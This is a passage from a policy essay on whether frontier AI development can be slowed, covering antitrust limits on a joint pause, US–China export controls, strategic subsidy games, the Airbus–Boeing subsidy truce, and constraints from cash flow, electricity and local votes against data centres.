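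Even Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He hopes instead for a "race to the top", in which a careful company attracts staff and customers and its competitors copy it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a company has to race towards superintelligence to lead such a contest, which induces others to race too. That seems right as long as leadership depends on having the best model. Admitting outside evaluators is a better example for Amodei, since any company can do it without having the best model.

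### How antitrust law gets in the way

The second step of the plan, a joint pause, may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever their justification. A joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output. Felstead explains that a company pausing alone raises little concern because there is no agreement.

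Felstead tests this on a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, much higher under a formal agreement, and in between if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but a plaintiff would also use them as evidence of an illegal agreement.

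Safety may be a poor defence against an antitrust claim. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an engineers' association, which had banned competitive bidding because it said bidding endangered the public. A company that lost could owe three times the damages. On 21 September, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers.

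AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call it a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because leading companies would profit from a rule that preserved their lead over smaller rivals. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

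A broad antitrust exemption is probably unnecessary. If Congress required every developer to stop at a defined level of danger, companies that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring, which would largely remove the antitrust problem. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Until then, antitrust law gives American companies a real reason not to coordinate, and they can also use it as an excuse if they don't want to.

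### How much room a leader has

A leader can slow down without being overtaken for as long as its lead lasts. Suppose the lead is *M* months of progress at the leader's former speed. If the leader slows to a fraction *u* of that speed and the rival advances at a fraction *v* of it, the lead lasts *M*/(*v* − *u*) months. The first two columns of results below assume that the rival advances as fast as the leader used to (*v* = 1).

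| Lead at the start | Leader stops | Leader at half speed | Leader at half speed, rival at three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

A two-week pause would shorten the US lead by at most two weeks, so the risk of China winning is a weak reason to refuse one. It is a stronger reason to refuse a long slowdown. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. If China kept advancing at the pace the US had set before slowing down, the US would need a lead of at least a year to delay that moment by a year without falling behind.

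The American lead probably isn't large, at least in published models. In late 2026 the best downloadable models are Chinese, and they trail the best public American models by some months. Axios described them in July as closing the gap. American labs also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap at the frontier is probably wider than it looks. Anthropic projects that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which suggests that the lead is now shorter than that.

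The gap in computing power is much larger. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's output this year will be 4% of Nvidia's, and China spends perhaps a fifth as much as the US on AI. These figures compare new supply, and China can also use imported, smuggled and rented chips. Still, with so much less compute, China would struggle to match the pace the US had set before slowing down on its own. China has kept close partly by copying, and it would have less to copy if the US slowed down. The US therefore probably has somewhat more room to slow down than a gap of some months implies.

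An individual company has less room to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic probably have much shorter leads over each other than over Chinese labs, so if either slowed down alone, an American rival would overtake it long before China caught up. If American companies slowed down together, the limit would instead be their lead over China. Antitrust law therefore matters to the US–China race, because it may restrict agreements between companies to slow down.

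### What export controls restrict

Slowing China would let the United States slow down for longer. If China advanced at three quarters of the old American speed, a six-month American lead would last two years instead of one with the United States at half speed, as the last column of the table shows. In Amodei's plan, which combines the two approaches, Washington would seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills to tighten those controls.

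The present controls began in October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most capable AI chips and the tools for making them. The rules also apply to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Nvidia designed less capable versions for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the department extended the limits to some of those.

For a long time the controls did much more to restrict where a chip went than who used it. A Chinese company could rent the same chips in a Malaysian or Thai data centre and train its models from home. A rule issued on 16 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) lists its main provisions:

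- It limits exports of advanced chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies remote access.
- Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must apply for a US licence to obtain advanced chips, because the department sees a higher risk that chips sold there will end up in China.
- Systems used by online retailers and social media companies are exempt.
- A global licensing rule from the Biden administration, which the department had refused to enforce since early 2025, formally ends.

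The exemption may be hard to enforce. Alibaba is an online retailer and ByteDance owns TikTok, but both also train large AI models. They can use the same chips to recommend videos or train models, so officials would need to know what a particular system is doing, not just who owns it.

### Whether controls slow China or make it self-sufficient

The best evidence that chips abroad mattered is the delay at Z.AI and the warning from Moonshot, both within weeks of the November rule. China's earlier progress is weak evidence of what strict enforcement would have done, because the controls had gaps. Reuters reports that the delay in replacing the Biden rule let billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reach data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

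Controls also give Chinese companies such as Tencent and ByteDance a reason to buy domestic chips. Guaranteed customers help Chinese chipmakers pay for new factories and learn from their mistakes. But Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, so some of this shift would have happened anyway. Part of China's chip shortage is also self-imposed, because Beijing chose to restrict purchases of Nvidia's H200.

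Both effects can be real because they work at different speeds. Suppose, for illustration, that China's computing capacity would grow by 60% a year without controls, and that controls halve that capacity immediately but raise its annual growth to 80%. After three years China would have 71% of the capacity it would otherwise have had, and it would take almost six years to make up the loss. If growth rose to 100% instead, it would take just over three years. Controls are therefore more attractive to people who expect the next few years to be decisive than to those who expect a contest lasting decades.

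So far the evidence suggests that the controls are slowing China in the short run. If Huawei's output halves relative to Nvidia's in 2027, as Anthropic's source expects, Chinese chipmakers are not yet catching up in total computing power. But that estimate comes from a supporter of the controls, and Chinese output could still be growing fast if Nvidia's is growing faster. The estimate also does not cover the 2030s, when the investment now under way would have its main effect.

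### How a defensive measure comes to look like an attack

Besides subsidies and purchasing rules, Beijing has answered with export controls of its own. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its controls again, Beijing banned the sale of both metals to the United States, though it later suspended the ban. Each government could describe its own measures as protection against the other's.

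This is the security dilemma, and it can arise even if neither side wants a conflict. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that its severity depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether others can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. It is most severe when attack is easier and the two kinds of measure look alike.

AI comes close to that case. A government can use the same data centre to find security holes and repair them or to find and exploit them, so a rival cannot tell its purpose from the outside. It is less clear whether attack has the advantage, but a government that believes AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage will act as if attack does.

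The Commerce Department presented the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements". From Washington's point of view, this is defensive. Officials in Beijing saw the US extend its controls to data centres in other countries as Trump set off for a summit with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. They could reasonably conclude that the US wanted to hold back China's whole economy, especially after American officials had spoken of "global dominance". In Richardson's equations, the rule would limit how fast China can build but also add to its grievance, which makes it want to build more.

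Proposals for pacing can create the same suspicion. Amodei says a coordinated strategy would give companies time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That reassures American readers, but a Chinese official could read it as asking China to accept second place permanently. The offer would look different if Washington said what China could do to have some controls relaxed, such as accepting inspections of its largest training runs. Without such a condition, controls give Beijing no reason to slow down, because it would face the same restrictions whether it raced or held back.

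By Jervis's reasoning, the exemption for shops and social media helps a little, because it tries to separate ordinary commerce from the uses Washington fears. A control aimed only at the largest clusters for training frontier models would alarm China less than one covering most advanced chips, because it would be easier to recognise as defensive. But it would also slow China less, because it would leave more compute in Chinese hands and Chinese developers might combine smaller clusters to get around it.

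## State subsidies and what they do to the race

Governments can also use subsidies to speed up building in their own countries. China puts public money into chip factories and data centres, and the United States helps pay for chip factories and exempts data-centre companies from a good deal of tax. The fourth premise of the argument that the race can't stop is that such support removes the market pressure that would otherwise slow building. Whether it does depends on how much the support is worth to a builder, and on whether the rival government backs down or starts subsidising too.

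### How a subsidy changes a rival's best choice

Economists used to see an export subsidy mainly as a gift to foreign customers. In the early 1980s, Barbara Spencer and James Brander showed that a subsidy could make the country paying for it richer if the industry has only a few large firms. *Strategic Trade Policy* (Spencer and Brander, 2008) explains that the gain comes from changing what the foreign competitor does.

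Krugman (1987), in *Is Free Trade Passé?*, gives an example in which Boeing and Airbus could each build a new 150-seat aircraft, but the market has room for only one. A firm that enters alone gains 100, and if both enter, each loses 5. Without a subsidy, Boeing commits first because it has a head start, and Airbus stays out. In the subsidy case, Europe promises, before Boeing commits, to pay Airbus 10 if it builds the aircraft, whatever Boeing does.

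| | Airbus, no subsidy | Airbus, subsidy of 10 | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both enter | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| Only Airbus enters | 100 | 110 | 0 |
| Only Boeing enters | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With the subsidy, Airbus does better by entering the market whether or not Boeing does. Boeing can see this, so it stays out rather than lose 5. The subsidy of 10 moves a profit of 100 from America to Europe. But if Boeing expected Europe to back down from its promise, it would enter anyway.

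If Washington also pays Boeing 10, both firms enter. Each firm makes 5 after the subsidy, but the subsidy costs taxpayers in its home country 10, so each country loses 5. With these numbers, the two governments are playing chicken. Once Europe has committed, America does better to give way and get nothing than to match the subsidy and lose 5.

Governments often match each other's subsidies anyway, partly because each wants a producer of its own. A country may not trust foreigners to supply it in a war, for instance. The table extends Krugman's example by assuming that each country gains an extra value V whenever its own firm produces, and that without subsidies each firm is equally likely to enter first. The values of V are invented.

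| V | Subsidise alone | Neither subsidises | Both subsidise | Only the rival subsidises | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | −5 | 0 | Chicken |
| 20 | 120 | 60 | 15 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 150 | 250 | 125 | 145 | 0 | Deadlock |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when V is between 5 and 110, and a deadlock when V is above 110. For both governments, advanced chips probably fall in one of these two ranges. Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia's H200 are some evidence of this.

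Profit alone can also produce a prisoner's dilemma if the market has room for both firms. In Spencer and Brander's main model, each firm chooses how much to sell in a third country, and each extra unit lowers the price for both. Suppose the price is 40 minus total sales, and each unit costs 10 to make. An unsubsidised firm then earns the most by selling half the difference between 30 and its rival's sales. Each subsidy below is the best for the government paying it, given what the other pays.

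| Subsidy per unit | Sales (home, rival) | Price | Home country's gain | Rival country's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Home pays 7.5 | 15, 7.5 | 17.5 | 112.5 | 56 |
| Both pay 6 | 12, 12 | 16 | 72 | 72 |

The home firm sells more because its costs have fallen, and the rival cuts its sales because the price has dropped. Each government gains by subsidising, whether or not the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Buyers gain from every subsidy, but the model assumes they all live in other countries, so neither government counts their gains. In fact, Americans and Chinese use a large share of the computing capacity that their own companies build. Leaving aside the dangers of frontier models, a subsidy contest over data centres would therefore cost the two countries less than the table implies.

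Krugman doubted that governments could use strategic trade theory well. They don't know the payoffs, and in a similar model where firms compete on price, the best policy is to tax exports rather than subsidize them. If a market has room for four or five firms, they compete and end up passing the subsidy on to customers. Supporting one industry also makes workers and materials more expensive for other industries.

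His second doubt applies strongly to cloud computing, which has several large providers and more customers than they can serve. A Chinese subsidy is unlikely to make Microsoft or Google leave that market. Chip-making is closer to the aircraft example because only a few firms can afford a new factory. Even in aircraft, though, Boeing and Airbus both stayed in business through decades of public support.

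### What China pays for

China's best-known programme is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which invests in chip companies. Asia Business Daily's *China Establishes 'Largest Ever' Semiconductor Fund* puts the first round at 98.7 billion yuan in 2014 and the second at 204.1 billion in 2019. The third, in May 2024, had capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). Fortune (2024) calls this almost as much as the first two combined, which implies a first round of at least 140 billion. The 98.7 billion figure may be the capital registered at the start.

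The finance ministry is the largest investor in the third round, with 17%, and China Development Bank's investment arm has 10%, according to a report by Che Pan. The six largest state banks also contributed.

In January 2025 the state set up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). Zhang (2025) reports that all of this money came from the third round of the Big Fund, so adding the two funds together would count it twice. A national venture capital fund is far larger, at an estimated 1 trillion yuan ($144 billion), according to Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026). It invests in many kinds of young technology companies, so little of its money is likely to pay for data centres.

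Local funds combine public and private money. In January 2026 three Shanghai funds chose 17 smaller funds to back, ten of them in chips or AI and the rest in biomedicine. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) puts the three funds' planned investment at 4.71 billion yuan and the combined size of the smaller funds at 22.89 billion yuan. Other investors would apparently supply almost four fifths of the smaller funds' money.

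Local governments also help with running costs. In late 2025, provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Those chips need more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same work, so part of the discount only offsets the extra power they use. Several cities hand out compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting computing power. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan's worth in July 2025.

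Rivalry with America is only one motive for this support. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, notes that the energy plan of June 2026 calls for connecting data centres to green power. Ma thinks Beijing wants them to use up surplus renewable electricity. Beijing would still have that reason to build if American companies stopped.

Rules favouring domestic chips may be worth more to Chinese chipmakers than the funds. The 80% quota for Chinese technology in Beijing's draft data-centre plan would squeeze out the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, according to The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026). Krugman explains that a protected home market can work like a subsidy because it raises the domestic firm's profits and lowers the foreign firm's. Since American export controls also keep Nvidia's best chips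 out of China, both governments are in effect protecting China's chipmakers from their strongest competitor.

### What the United States pays for

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $53 billion, mostly for chip factories and research. Bork notes in *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry* that this is about as large as the Big Fund's third round. The Big Fund buys shares and could get its money back, while the American programme began mainly with grants. A separate tax credit covered 25% of the cost of a chip plant, and Congress raised it to 35% in July 2025.

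The same law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including servers, from their taxable profits in the first year. This mostly changes when they pay tax. At a tax rate of 21% and an interest rate of 8%, writing off $100 of servers at once instead of evenly over five years is worth about $2.90. The benefit is not capped, so it grows with every server a company buys, but it does little for a developer that makes no profit.

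More than 30 states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, gave up almost $1 billion this way in the 2023 fiscal year. States offer these exemptions partly to compete with neighbours that do the same. Much of the money probably affects where in America companies build more than how much they build.

The federal government also offers land and loans. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres and power plants, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. That November it lent $1 billion to Constellation Energy to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft had agreed to buy. In August 2025 the government also turned $8.9 billion of support, most of it promised under the CHIPS Act, into a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

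### Private America and state-run China

These programmes blur the usual contrast between a private American build-out and a state-run Chinese one, especially since private companies do much of China's building. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argues that US policy has gone well beyond deregulation to include direct investment, subsidies and export controls. It traces many of these measures to the Biden administration. It also cites OpenAI's threats to move its business elsewhere if the government did not give it enough support.

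Bad news still affects the two kinds of support differently. American tax breaks shrink when private investment does, because a company that stops buying servers gets no write-off. They make each project a little cheaper, which could save a marginal project but not one that would lose a lot of money.

China's state telecom companies and banks can keep investing for longer because their managers answer to officials who may care more about capacity than profit. The annual cost of Beijing's draft plan would be about 43% of what Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend on AI in 2026. The claim that the state removes market pressure to slow down is therefore more convincing for China, but even there it applies to only part of the construction.

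American investors might also keep spending for too long if they expected a government rescue. Suppose a data centre has a 60% chance of gaining 30 and a 40% chance of losing 50. It loses 2 on average, so nobody should build it. But if investors think there is a 50% chance that the government would cover half of any loss, their expected loss in the bad case falls to 37.5, and the project gains 3 on average. The expectation of a rescue can have this effect before the government spends anything or records it in a budget.

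The AI Now Institute believes that talk of a race with China has encouraged this hope by making the leading companies seem "too strategically important" to fail. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the industry's borrowing. She soon withdrew the remark, and David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. It is hard to know how many lenders believed him. A government that has told voters it must beat China would find it difficult to let a leading AI company collapse.

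### How much a subsidy is worth to a builder

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, provides the best evidence on the size of these incentives. It models the construction, equipment and running costs, revenue and taxes of data centres in different countries, and finds that the time a data centre needs to start operating matters most. For an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre, a one-year delay costs more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its total value. The table converts the study's other comparisons into rough dollar amounts.

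| Change | Cost compared with a one-year delay | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | 100% | $500m or more |
| Electricity prices double | Less than 100% | Less than the delay |
| Typical state tax incentives end | About 60% | $300m |
| Moderate tariffs on GPU servers | About a third | $170m |

Losing the state incentives would therefore cost about 3% of the data centre's value, roughly as much as a seven-month delay. That could easily determine whether a company builds in Ohio or Virginia, but it is too little to explain why companies are building so much. Repealing every state exemption would probably slow construction only slightly. A fairly small drop in what investors expect AI to earn would slow it more.

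Servers and other computing equipment make up most of a data centre's cost, and their prices are similar around the world. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy conclude that subsidies "must be very large to move the needle significantly". If doubling the price of electricity costs an American data centre at most about $500 million, halving it would save at most about $250 million. Chinese power discounts probably save a similar share of a project's cost or less, after allowing for the extra power that Chinese chips use.

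The model also suggests that a government can help builders more by cutting waiting times than by giving them money. With a one-year delay, the United States falls to fifth place in the study's ranking of countries, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Federal land that comes with quick permits and a grid connection could be worth more than a tax exemption. China's control over its grid may help its builders more than its funds do, although a fast connection has limited use without good chips.

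The study aims to help democracies build faster than authoritarian states. It compares how attractive a single data centre would be in different places, so its findings may not hold for a programme that subsidises a whole industry. The case for large effects is clearer for chip factories, since a 35% tax credit is far larger relative to the cost of a plant than 3% is to the value of a data centre. Without state money, China would probably have a much smaller chip industry.

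### Waste and idle data centres in China

Subsidies can also produce capacity that nobody uses. Fortune reports that China's earlier attempts to build a chip industry included notable failures and corruption scandals as well as some successes. Local officials had reason to approve data centres regardless of demand, because construction brings investment and makes a province look modern.

China's five-year plan of March 2026 is evidence that some of its data centres are underused. Schaefer, in *Forum*, a collection of comments on the plan, says that it calls for a national network to send work to underused data centres. The plan also tries to stop local officials from wasting capital on ill-considered projects. The amount of idle capacity is less certain. Reuters reported in July 2025 that centres backed by local governments had created a glut, with only 20–30% of capacity in use, but this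 average can hide large differences between old and new equipment.

Surplus computing capacity can sit idle despite the chip shortage that has held back Z.AI and Moonshot, because training a large model takes thousands of advanced chips with fast links between them. Small clusters of older chips in distant provinces are a poor substitute, and chips from different makers often need different software. Schaefer connects the plan's emphasis on efficiency to American export controls, which have pushed China to get more out of the hardware it has.

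Washington therefore cannot reliably judge China's AI capability from its spending. When American companies ask for government help, they quote Chinese spending totals that include empty data centres, which add nothing to China's frontier models. If the national network succeeds, some of the idle capacity will become useful, mainly for answering customers' requests, which is much easier to spread across scattered sites than training one large model.

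### The Airbus–Boeing truce

If subsidies leave both countries worse off, the obvious remedy is a treaty that limits them, which Spencer and Brander recommend. Krugman adds that its rules must be simple enough for everyone to see when a country breaks them. The aircraft industry has tried such limits more than once. A 1992 agreement between the United States and Europe allowed some support, but Airbus overtook its American rivals in deliveries in the following decade (Rogelberg 2026, *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce*). In 2004 each side brought a case against the other at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

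The WTO found fault with both American and European aircraft subsidies. It allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods in 2019 and the EU to put tariffs on $4 billion of American goods a year later, according to Air Freight News' *US and EU near deadline on $11.5 billion tariffs*. The tariffs hit makers of cheese, wine, spirits and tobacco, who had nothing to do with aircraft.

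In June 2021 the two sides suspended these tariffs for five years. They agreed that any financing for large civil aircraft should be on market terms, and promised an "open and transparent process". Three things helped them agree. The tariffs were already hurting both sides, so each could offer the other relief. The dispute concerned only two main companies, so each government knew whose subsidies it wanted to limit. The two sides also had a common competitor in China. In *Statement by President Joseph R. Biden, Jr*, Biden (2021) said they would work together against China's "non-market practices" in the sector.

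The five-year truce on tariffs expired in July 2026. Just before the deadline, the European Commission extended its suspension of tariffs, arguing that the United States had not brought back its own, as MLex's *EU Commission prolongs pause on tariffs in Airbus-Boeing dispute* (2026) reports. The United States made no official announcement, but four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the two sides had effectively set the dispute aside for the time being, according to Air Freight News' *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus*. The truce outlasted its formal term because each side could see that the other was still keeping to it.

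The promise about subsidies has held up less well. On 29 June the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, announced €3 billion ($3.4 billion) in loans to Airbus, its largest ever to a company. Boeing asked Washington to find out the terms. In October the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that his office had received "no details about this loan" and warned that it put the truce at risk.

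The EU replied that the loan paid for general research and fully complied with the 2021 agreement, according to Naharnet's *US official warns EU Airbus loan puts trade deal at risk* (2026). It promised to provide the necessary information. Neither side had brought back the tariffs by 27 October.

Tariffs are public, but outsiders cannot tell whether a loan is on market terms without seeing the contract. Even then, the parties can disagree about what a private lender would have charged. Subsidies also take forms that a treaty's drafters may not expect. For example, the economist Gernot Klepper described an exchange-rate guarantee that was due to pay German Airbus some 240 million marks in 1990.

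AI would be harder on all these counts. The United States and China would have to watch dozens of companies and hundreds of local governments, and define many kinds of support. They also lack a common competitor, the role China played in bringing America and Europe together. But each could still offer the other some relief from tariffs and export controls.

### Limits on export credits

An older agreement covers export credits, the loans and guarantees that governments offer to help foreign customers buy their countries' goods. In the 1970s rich countries were undercutting one another's interest rates, at growing expense to their treasuries. In 1978 they adopted an arrangement, run through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), that set minimum interest rates, maximum repayment periods and a minimum down payment of 15%. The arrangement is not a treaty, and no court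 enforces it.

The agreement has lasted because governments gain little by cheating. A government that wants to offer better terms than the rules allow must tell the others first, and they may then match its offer before the customer has signed. In the repeated games discussed earlier, restraint fails when a cheat can profit for too long before its rival responds. The limits are also numbers in a contract, which are much easier to check than a requirement that loans be "fair".

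Brazil and Canada show both the value and the limits of such rules. The two countries fought four WTO cases between 1996 and the early 2000s over support for their regional jet makers, Embraer and Bombardier. Although Brazil is not an OECD member, it joined the aircraft version of the export credit rules in 2007. In 2017 it opened a fifth case, over Canadian support for developing a new Bombardier aircraft, a kind of subsidy the credit rules did not cover.

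China has never joined the general arrangement. In 2012 Washington and Beijing agreed to work on wider rules that would include China, and other countries joined the talks. The United States, the EU and several others suspended the talks in November 2020 for lack of progress. By then China had become the largest provider of export credits, so it had more to lose from limits than the countries asking for them. It was also reluctant to disclose its terms.

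Both governments now promote AI exports, and a limit on cheap loans for foreign data centres might be the easiest subsidy agreement for them to write. It would not restrict construction at home, and Beijing would still have to disclose its loan contracts, which it was unwilling to do in those eight years of talks.

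## Money, electricity and voters as limits on construction

Construction could slow even without a US–China agreement if builders ran out of money, electricity or sites, or if voters or judges stopped some projects. Any of these limits could ease before it had much effect, and a limit that applied only in the United States would leave China free to catch up.

### Spending has overtaken cash

Three of the four largest American builders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Free cash flow is the money a business has left from its ordinary activities after paying its running costs and capital expenditure. When it is negative, the company has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares.

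| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | −$33.5bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn (including leases) | $18.6bn |

Alphabet's figure looks worse than usual because it includes a $5.2 billion EU fine and the cost of stocking chips to sell. But the four companies' cash spending on long-lasting assets rose 108% in a year, while their operating cash flow rose only 10.4%, according to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026). Arete Research, a London firm, expects capital expenditure to take nearly all of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow this year (Saxena, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, 2026).

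Suppose the four companies' operating cash flow is about $730 billion in 2026, roughly the same as their planned spending, and grows by another 10% in 2027, to about $800 billion. If they spent the trillion dollars that Fitzgerald thinks likely, they would need about $200 billion of outside money.

Technology companies can raise money for construction in several ways. Meta has more than $82 billion in cash and securities, and could sell shares or bonds. Phillips (2026) points out in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that new shares could dilute existing holdings and that debt adds expense and risk. Companies can also have someone else borrow the money. In October 2025 Meta set up a $27 billion joint venture with funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl to build its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. The funds own 80% of the venture, and Meta rents the buildings. Such leases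 keep much of the debt off a company's books, but the company still has to pay the rent if demand for AI is lower than expected.

If investors lost confidence, lenders would charge higher interest, and companies would have to sell more shares to raise the same amount. Unprofitable AI developers and specialised cloud companies would probably have to cut back first. Some of them are large customers of the big four, which would then lose revenue too. OpenAI, for example, agreed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft's Azure.

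Even so, if their profits held up, the big four could spend about as much in 2027 as in 2026 without raising outside money. A loss of confidence would therefore probably stop spending from growing before it caused a large fall. Spending would fall much further only if customers also left, and so far they are buying more. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% over the year, and Microsoft's contracts for future business rose 73% to $677 billion. The rating agency S&P expects six large builders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029, which gives lenders who share that view a reason to keep lending.

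### America is short of power and China is short of chips

Money cannot buy equipment that nobody has made yet. Microsoft planned to spend about $50 billion in the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion, because outside suppliers delivered some computing capacity late. It also cut its plan for the year by $5 billion. Intel told investors that shortages of memory, packaging and other components had held back its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). (Packaging is the step that joins a processor to its memory and connects both to the rest of the machine.)

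The International Energy Agency (IEA) described the same problem on a larger scale in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026. Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA projects that they will use 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies. The increase equals the output of about 59 one-gigawatt power stations running all the time, and AI facilities account for around three quarters of it. The IEA also warned about the strain on grids, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

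That is growth of about 16% a year, far slower than the recent growth in spending. The two rates are not directly comparable, since newer chips do more work with the same electricity and some of the extra spending reflects higher prices. But companies cannot turn every extra dollar into working capacity. The IEA blames slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's summary, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the IEA does not expect companies to build them all.

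These shortages are more likely to delay construction than to cap it. High prices give memory makers a reason to build factories, and a data-centre company that cannot wait for the grid can install gas turbines on site, if it can get them. But new factories and power lines take years, so the shortages could slow construction for much of the period in which supporters of racing expect the contest to be decided.

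China, by contrast, is short of advanced chips because of export controls and weak domestic production. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has renewable power to spare, but cheap electricity cannot make up for the missing chips. More power stations would therefore add a good deal of AI capacity in America but very little in China.

The memory shortage affects both countries. Chinese designers need fast memory for their own AI chips, and the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced memory to China since December 2024.

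### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts votes in 13 states but finds the same pattern.

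Ohio held 21 of the votes on data centre measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts and another five banned all data centres. Several Ohio measures won around 70% of the vote or more. In October, 71% of Ohioans polled supported a temporary ban on new data centre construction.

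State governments have also begun to restrict data centres. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause on new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts. It was the first statewide moratorium, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). In October, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, told regulators to stop approving air and water permits for data centres until July 2027, according to *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (The Corvallis Advocate, 2026).

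Pauses in Texas and Georgia would matter more, because companies are building so much there. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for one. Before winning the Texas governor's race, Gina Hinojosa urged her opponent to impose one until the legislature could pass restrictions. Democrats also won control of the commission that regulates Georgia's electricity companies for the first time since 1996. But politicians don't always keep campaign promises, and in August governors were still hesitant to follow New York, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

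A company that meets a local ban can usually build elsewhere, and because delay is expensive, it has good reason to do so quickly. Bans in a few dozen towns can therefore do little by themselves to slow national construction. They are more effective when power is scarce, because each ban may remove one of the few sites with a good grid connection.

Some towns also want the tax revenue. Umatilla, a small Oregon town, has more than 20 data-centre projects operating or under development, about a fifth of the state's total. In October, five of its six councillors voted to declare a state of emergency over the money they expected the town to lose from Kotek's pause, and authorised the city manager to go to court, according to Heatmap's *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026).

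Voters complain mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution, not about the danger of losing control of AI. Companies could answer some of these complaints by paying for their own power and cooling, which would weaken the opposition without making frontier models any safer. Companies building in China don't face comparable votes.

### The suit to stop new models

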